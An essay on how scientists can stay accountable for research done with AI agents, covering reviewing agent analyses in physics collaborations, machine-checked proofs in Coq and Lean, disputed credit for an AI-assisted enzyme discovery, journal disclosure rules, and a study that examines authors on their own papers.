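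Particle physicists have long dealt with the first case. Suppose they run a classifier on 10,000 known electrons and it identifies 9,800. Its efficiency is 98%, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.14 percentage points, and an analyst can use that number without knowing how the program works. Someone can defend the classifier by defending the test. She has to know whether the test electrons resemble the particles in the analysis and whether the detector has changed since the test, but calibrators routinely deal with these questions. Ortmann therefore seems to be right about this case.

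Koskinen's objection is stronger when classification involves moral or social judgement. If a program sorts a million social media posts into hateful and harmless, its overall accuracy won't show whether it wrongly labels posts in one group's slang as hateful more often than posts in another's. In her 2024 answer, she wanted someone to be able to explain the criteria for individual classifications.

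In the second case, a specialist reads the code, repeats the important calculations and asks for changes, as the physicists did when they supervised agents measuring thrust. She takes over the responsibility a human analyst would have had, so the rule holds. Her dependence on the agent is translucent because she could have done the work herself.

The specialist accountable for a part may not have time to review it properly. The MIT group's system takes about ten hours per analysis, so if it ran continuously it would finish about 17 a week. If each analysis needed 40 hours of careful review, one such system would occupy 17 specialists full-time. A collaboration with fewer specialists would have to slow the agents down or review the work less carefully. If it reviewed less carefully, each part would still have a named person, but that person would no longer understand it.

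The specialist also can't ask the agent a year later why it made an odd choice, as she could with a colleague. A new session can offer a plausible explanation, but it has only the saved files to go on, so she should test the explanation, for example by reversing the choice and rerunning the analysis.

The rule fails in the third case if nobody reads the work before signing the paper. The reviewing systems may still catch many errors, but if they share the agent's weaknesses, they will miss many of the errors the agent missed, just as two physics teams with correlated errors do. Errors would probably be less correlated between models from different companies, although those models learn from much of the same text.

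A collaboration could test its AI reviewers by planting 100 known mistakes in old analyses and counting how many they found, much as LIGO tested its analysts with planted signals. If they found 90, it could estimate that they catch about 90% of such mistakes, give or take 3 percentage points. The reviewers would then be a validated instrument, and the people who ran the test could take responsibility for it. But the planted mistakes would be of kinds that people had already thought of, so the collaboration would learn little about how well the reviewers catch new kinds.

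People would also have to resist using the score for other purposes. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) warns that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context, and that AI tools for evaluating research are particularly prone to this. An AI reviewer good at finding bugs in code might be poor at judging whether a background estimate makes physical sense.

The fourth case existed before AI agents. Nobody can trace a climate model's errors to its parts, and Humphreys thought in 2009 that scientific simulations were already too fast and complex for any group of people to follow. Scientists can still compare a simulation's results with observations. If an AI system reported a new particle based on reasoning that nobody could follow, physicists could look for the particle with another detector. Until they did, the only good reason to believe in it would be the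 system's track record.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

In mathematics, a computer can check a result completely even if no person can follow it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, then used a computer to show that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing five colours. Many mathematicians were uneasy because nobody could repeat the computer's part by hand. But the part that people had checked by hand contained mistakes, which Appel and Haken corrected in a book in 1989.

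In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-color theorem's proof in Coq, a proof assistant. A Coq proof states every step in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians who trust the kernel don't have to trust the proof's author. The kernel satisfies Koskinen's third premise rather well, because it is short enough for experts to understand in full.

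This makes it possible to accept a proof from an AI system without knowing how the system found it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (2026) published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a newer proof assistant. One mathematician refereeing a manuscript a week would need about 14 years to finish. The kernel can check the formal proofs much faster, but it can't check manuscripts that lack them. OpenAI acknowledges that those manuscripts could contain errors, according to The Next Web (2026) in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

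Even a valid formal proof may prove the wrong thing. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement a − b + b = a is true in school algebra, but for Lean's natural numbers it fails whenever b is larger than a. Someone who forgot this could write a theorem that looks right but means something else, and the kernel would accept any valid proof of it. A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so a person could well take responsibility for what the theorem states while relying on the kernel to check the proof.

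At a panel of journal editors in August 2026, an audience member asked whether Lean could make it easier to check AI-generated proofs. Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Publishing* that one editor thought it might help, while another, Paul Albert, wondered whether an AI checker would repeat the error of the AI that wrote the proof. That worry is reasonable for a language model that reads proofs, but it doesn't apply to Lean's kernel, which isn't a language model and doesn't learn from data. It does apply to the translation into Lean, because a model that misunderstands a theorem while translating it may well approve its own translation.

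A formal proof may also leave mathematicians with no idea why the theorem is true, which is often what they wanted to learn. In experimental physics, a proof assistant could confirm that a Higgs mass follows from a set of photon energies and a statistical model, but it couldn't discover that a cable was loose.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

An accountable person also has to be able to say where the work came from. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that the company was claiming a part for its model in a biological discovery. But a group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

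The two claims could both be true, since Claude could have helped with a discovery that was already well advanced. To divide the credit, we would need to know what the group told the model, when, and whether any of it contributed to the result Anthropic announced. A scientist who had used a colleague's unpublished findings could answer such questions and would risk her reputation by lying. Because a model's account of where it got an idea isn't reliable evidence, and the model has no career to lose, the people who ran it and the company that built it would have to answer instead.

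Better records of how researchers use AI would help. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers preserve the model's version and settings, the prompts, the outputs and the human edits, so that others can inspect them like any other research material. These records would show what people told the model in a recorded conversation, but not which parts of that conversation, or of the model's training, an idea depended on. Some records would also have to stay confidential, so Binkyte and colleagues replaced sensitive text in their own demonstration with digital fingerprints, which can reveal later tampering without revealing the content.

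The editors' panel discussed a related danger, that a reviewer who uploads a manuscript to an AI service may expose its unpublished ideas to the company that runs the service. An audience member asked who should get credit if an AI system produced correct and creative research but couldn't be an author. Yan and colleagues report no answer, though two of the editors accepted that AI might eventually supply a major share of a paper's ideas.

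### What journals require

Journals generally refuse to list AI systems as authors because, as the medical editors say, a program can't take responsibility. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks this reason would also rule out some human authors, since large collaborations often have no one who can answer for the whole paper (reported in Mirończuk 2026, *When disclosure rules are not enough*). If ATLAS's members can be authors without meeting that standard, failing to meet it can't disqualify an AI system.

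Mirończuk answers that authors need only be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own contribution, not produce the work from scratch. This is close to the rule for big science, and it explains why a physicist who knows only the muon system can be an author. He holds that a language model can't understand or defend anything, which is debatable now that agents can answer detailed questions about their analyses. But he also says that a model isn't the kind of agent that can bear responsibility, which is enough to exclude it under the rule.

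The authorship rules of ATLAS, CMS and LIGO are also written for human members. An agent could probably complete some of the software tasks that qualify newcomers to ATLAS for authorship. But the threat of expulsion gives LIGO's members a reason to be honest, and it would not influence an agent. Under these rules, it makes more sense to treat an agent's code as the work of the member who submits it.

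Journals differ on what human authors must disclose about their use of AI. JAMA, an American medical journal, requires authors to disclose the tool, its version and developer, the date, the purpose and the content affected. It forbids them to use AI to draft opinion articles, letters or replies to reviewers. According to Yan and colleagues, the *Annals of Statistics* had no specific policy on AI in August 2026, though its general standards still applied. One member of their audience had consulted many models about a hundred times for one project and could no longer tell which model had contributed what.

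Few authors disclose that they used AI. A study that Mirończuk cites found that about 70% of the journals it examined had AI policies, but only about 0.1% of the articles published since 2023 contained explicit disclosures. The share had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, though other signs suggested that far more authors were using AI. Even an honest disclosure shows only that the author used a model, not whether she understood what it produced.

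### Examining the authors

One way to check whether an author understands her part of a paper is to test her on it. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads a manuscript and an author's description of what she contributed, then uses a language model to write an exam for her. She might have to explain a choice of method that the paper doesn't justify, or say when the method would fail. A program then marks her answers.

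They tried it on 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly doctoral students. Each took two exams, one on a paper of their own and one on an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. Each exam had eight questions and a 15-minute limit. The average mark was 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones.

Payan and colleagues summarise the difference with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen own-paper exam has a higher mark than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper exam, counting a tie as half. The AUC was 0.90, equivalent to about 865 of the 961 possible pairs (31 × 31). A useless test would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Multiple-choice questions contributed little because people could find the answers by searching the text, and excluding these questions raised the AUC to 0.934.

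One participant had asked an AI system to walk him through the unfamiliar paper beforehand. He scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own paper. Another prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6, nearly as high as the 53.1 she scored on her own paper, which was in a related area.

These results are promising, but the test isn't accurate enough to justify rejecting anyone. Payan and colleagues estimate that it would wrongly flag at least about 20% of genuine authors. Suppose 1,000 people submit papers to a conference and 50 of them don't understand what they submitted. The test would flag about 190 of the 950 who do. Even if it caught all 50 who don't, about four out of five people flagged would understand their papers. Three participants did worse on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. One participant whose answer the marking program rejected protested, "I made this up myself".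 Many weren't sure how much detail to give.

It is also unclear how well the test separates knowledge of a paper from knowledge of its field. People scored no better on unfamiliar papers from their own field than on papers from other fields, to a statistically significant degree, but the two groups had only 16 and 15 people, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The study also didn't include anyone who had submitted a paper written by AI. Such a person might study the paper carefully and pass. That would be a failure if the test were meant to catch people who hadn't done the work, but a success under the rule for big science, because somebody could then defend the paper.

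The exam suits collaborations because it is meant to cover only what people say they contributed, but three participants got questions that only a co-author could have answered. One of them said he should ask why his colleague had done it that way, which would often be the right answer in ATLAS or CMS.

A review committee could use the same idea without the software by asking the person responsible for an agent's work to explain its choices aloud. Several participants wanted a conversation where they could clarify their answers, and reviewers could follow up on anything vague. But the person might, like Collins, speak fluently about work they can't do, and miss a mistake in the code.
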